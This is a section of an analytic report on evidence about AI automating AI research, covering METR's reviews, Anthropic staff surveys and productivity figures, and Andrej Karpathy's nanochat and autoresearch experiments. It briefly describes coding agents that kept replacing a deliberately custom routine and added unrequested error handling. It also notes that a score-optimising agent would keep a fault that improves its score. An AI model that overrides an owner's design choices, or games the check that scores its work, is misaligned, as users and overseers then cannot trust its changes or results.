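METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour had a weight of 70% instead of 50%, a k of 2.5 would require labour to rise 3.7-fold instead of 6.3-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes some of the recent progress to models having become easier to improve, and thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

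### What staff hand over and what they keep

In August 2025, Anthropic conducted its largest published survey, questioning 132 engineers and researchers and interviewing 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive (Anthropic, 2025). But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

The delegation and productivity results from Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* are hard to interpret. The lowest answer on delegation is "0–20%", so a person who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as one who could delegate a day a week, and the question doesn't define "fully delegate". The productivity question has six answers for getting more done, one for no change and one for getting less done. The survey has no question about how often Claude's code was wrong. Its first question is the respondent's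 name, which may have discouraged blunt answers about the employer's product. About half the respondents had answered a post on Slack, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented. Self-reported productivity gains can also be wrong, as developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their own gains from AI.

The interviews are more useful. Staff delegated work that was self-contained, dull or easy to check, including throwaway research code. One said Claude was amazing where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", meaning where the ratio of c to T is not large. Staff kept high-level planning and design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation for themselves. OpenAI's researchers later criticised their own agents' research judgment too. Some people spent more time on tasks with Claude than without it because they had to debug and clean up its code.

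The most relevant figure for deep learning comes from usage records of the team that trains Anthropic's base models. Building new features made up 54.6% of the team's Claude Code use, and much of that was running extra experiments.

The best models available to these staff were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which both solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified at launch. That is far higher than 0–20%, but SWE-bench supplies the problem description and the tests, whereas engineers at work have to define the problem and judge the answer themselves.

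### When the tests run out

Because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the autonomy tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge that the model couldn't yet automate the company's research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic reported in Claude Opus 4.6's system card that none of the 16 thought three months of work on tools and scaffolding could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher. They said it was weak at managing its own work on ambiguous week-long tasks and at understanding the organisation's priorities when making trade-offs.

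This is the clearest case of staff judgment differing from benchmark results. Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on Anthropic's tests and had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the people who worked with it wouldn't have given it a junior colleague's job. Neither weakness is likely to show up in a benchmark whose tasks have complete instructions and end within a day.

The survey's sixteen respondents are too few to settle the matter. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, because a "yes" could have put the model above a threshold in the company's safety policy.

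The productivity figures in these surveys have risen quickly:

| Date | Who answered | Reported speed or output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times (average) |
| November 2025, for Opus 4.5 | Heavy users of Claude | 2 times (median), over 3 times (mean) |
| April 2026, for Mythos Preview | Technical staff | 4 times |
| October 2026 | Staff voting on Slack | 12 times (average) |

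The groups and questions differ too much for the table to show a rate of growth. The November figures come from wunan, in *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread that includes doubts about them. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few very high answers pulled it up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the April figure, taken literally, means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The article considers that very unlikely. Staff may have had something narrower in mind, such as how much code they finished.

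Counting code doesn't resolve this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers in the second quarter of 2026 contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that the increase still implies that researchers' output more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Colleagues at METR disagree with him, and nobody has shown that the code is as good.

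### Two experiences with nanochat

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described using agents twice on the same deep-learning project, with opposite results. In October 2025 he released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that train a small chatbot from raw text and serve it on a web page, for about $100 in computing. He wrote on X that he had typed nearly all of it himself with autocomplete. He had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful", possibly because the code was too unlike their training data. At the time, the best agents solved about three quarters of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

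Karpathy gave an example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month. When several chips train one network, they have to combine their gradients at each step. Most PyTorch programs use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also added needless error handling and called outdated functions.

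Karpathy had more success using AI to help rewrite the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, in Rust, a language he knows less well. He already had a Python version that he understood, and tests to compare the two. The agents were therefore useful for reproducing known behaviour that a test could check, but unhelpful when the code was deliberately unusual.

In March 2026, Karpathy published autoresearch, a small program in which an agent edits a training script, trains a network for five minutes and checks the loss on held-out text. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen and discards it otherwise. The agent isn't supposed to touch the code that calculates the score. Karpathy left an agent working this way on a 12-layer version of nanochat for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He then tested those on a 24-layer network, where they helped too.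 Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

About 97% of the attempts produced no improvement, but the project still got faster because rejecting a bad change took minutes of computing and none of Karpathy's time. The test on the larger network makes it less likely that the gains were due to luck.

Some of the 20 changes corrected Karpathy's own oversights. He had left out a scaling factor in the attention layers, which spread the network's attention too widely, and had forgotten to regularise one group of weights. Both faults were silent, so an agent can evidently remove a silent fault without identifying it, if the fault worsens the score. It would keep a fault that improves the score, such as test photographs leaking into the factory's training set.

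The two experiences are hard to compare because they were five months apart, and the agents had also improved in that time. Karpathy himself wrote in early 2026 that coding agents had basically only started working in December. Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, making training code run faster, and the results give an idea of how much a newer model can matter. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These are Anthropic's own unaudited figures, published days after it filed to go public.

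The tokenizer is better evidence for the effect of a clear check, because Karpathy used AI on it while agents were failing on other parts of the same project. But this is still one expert's recollection of one small program, and people are more likely to write about an agent that did something remarkable than about one that wasted their time.
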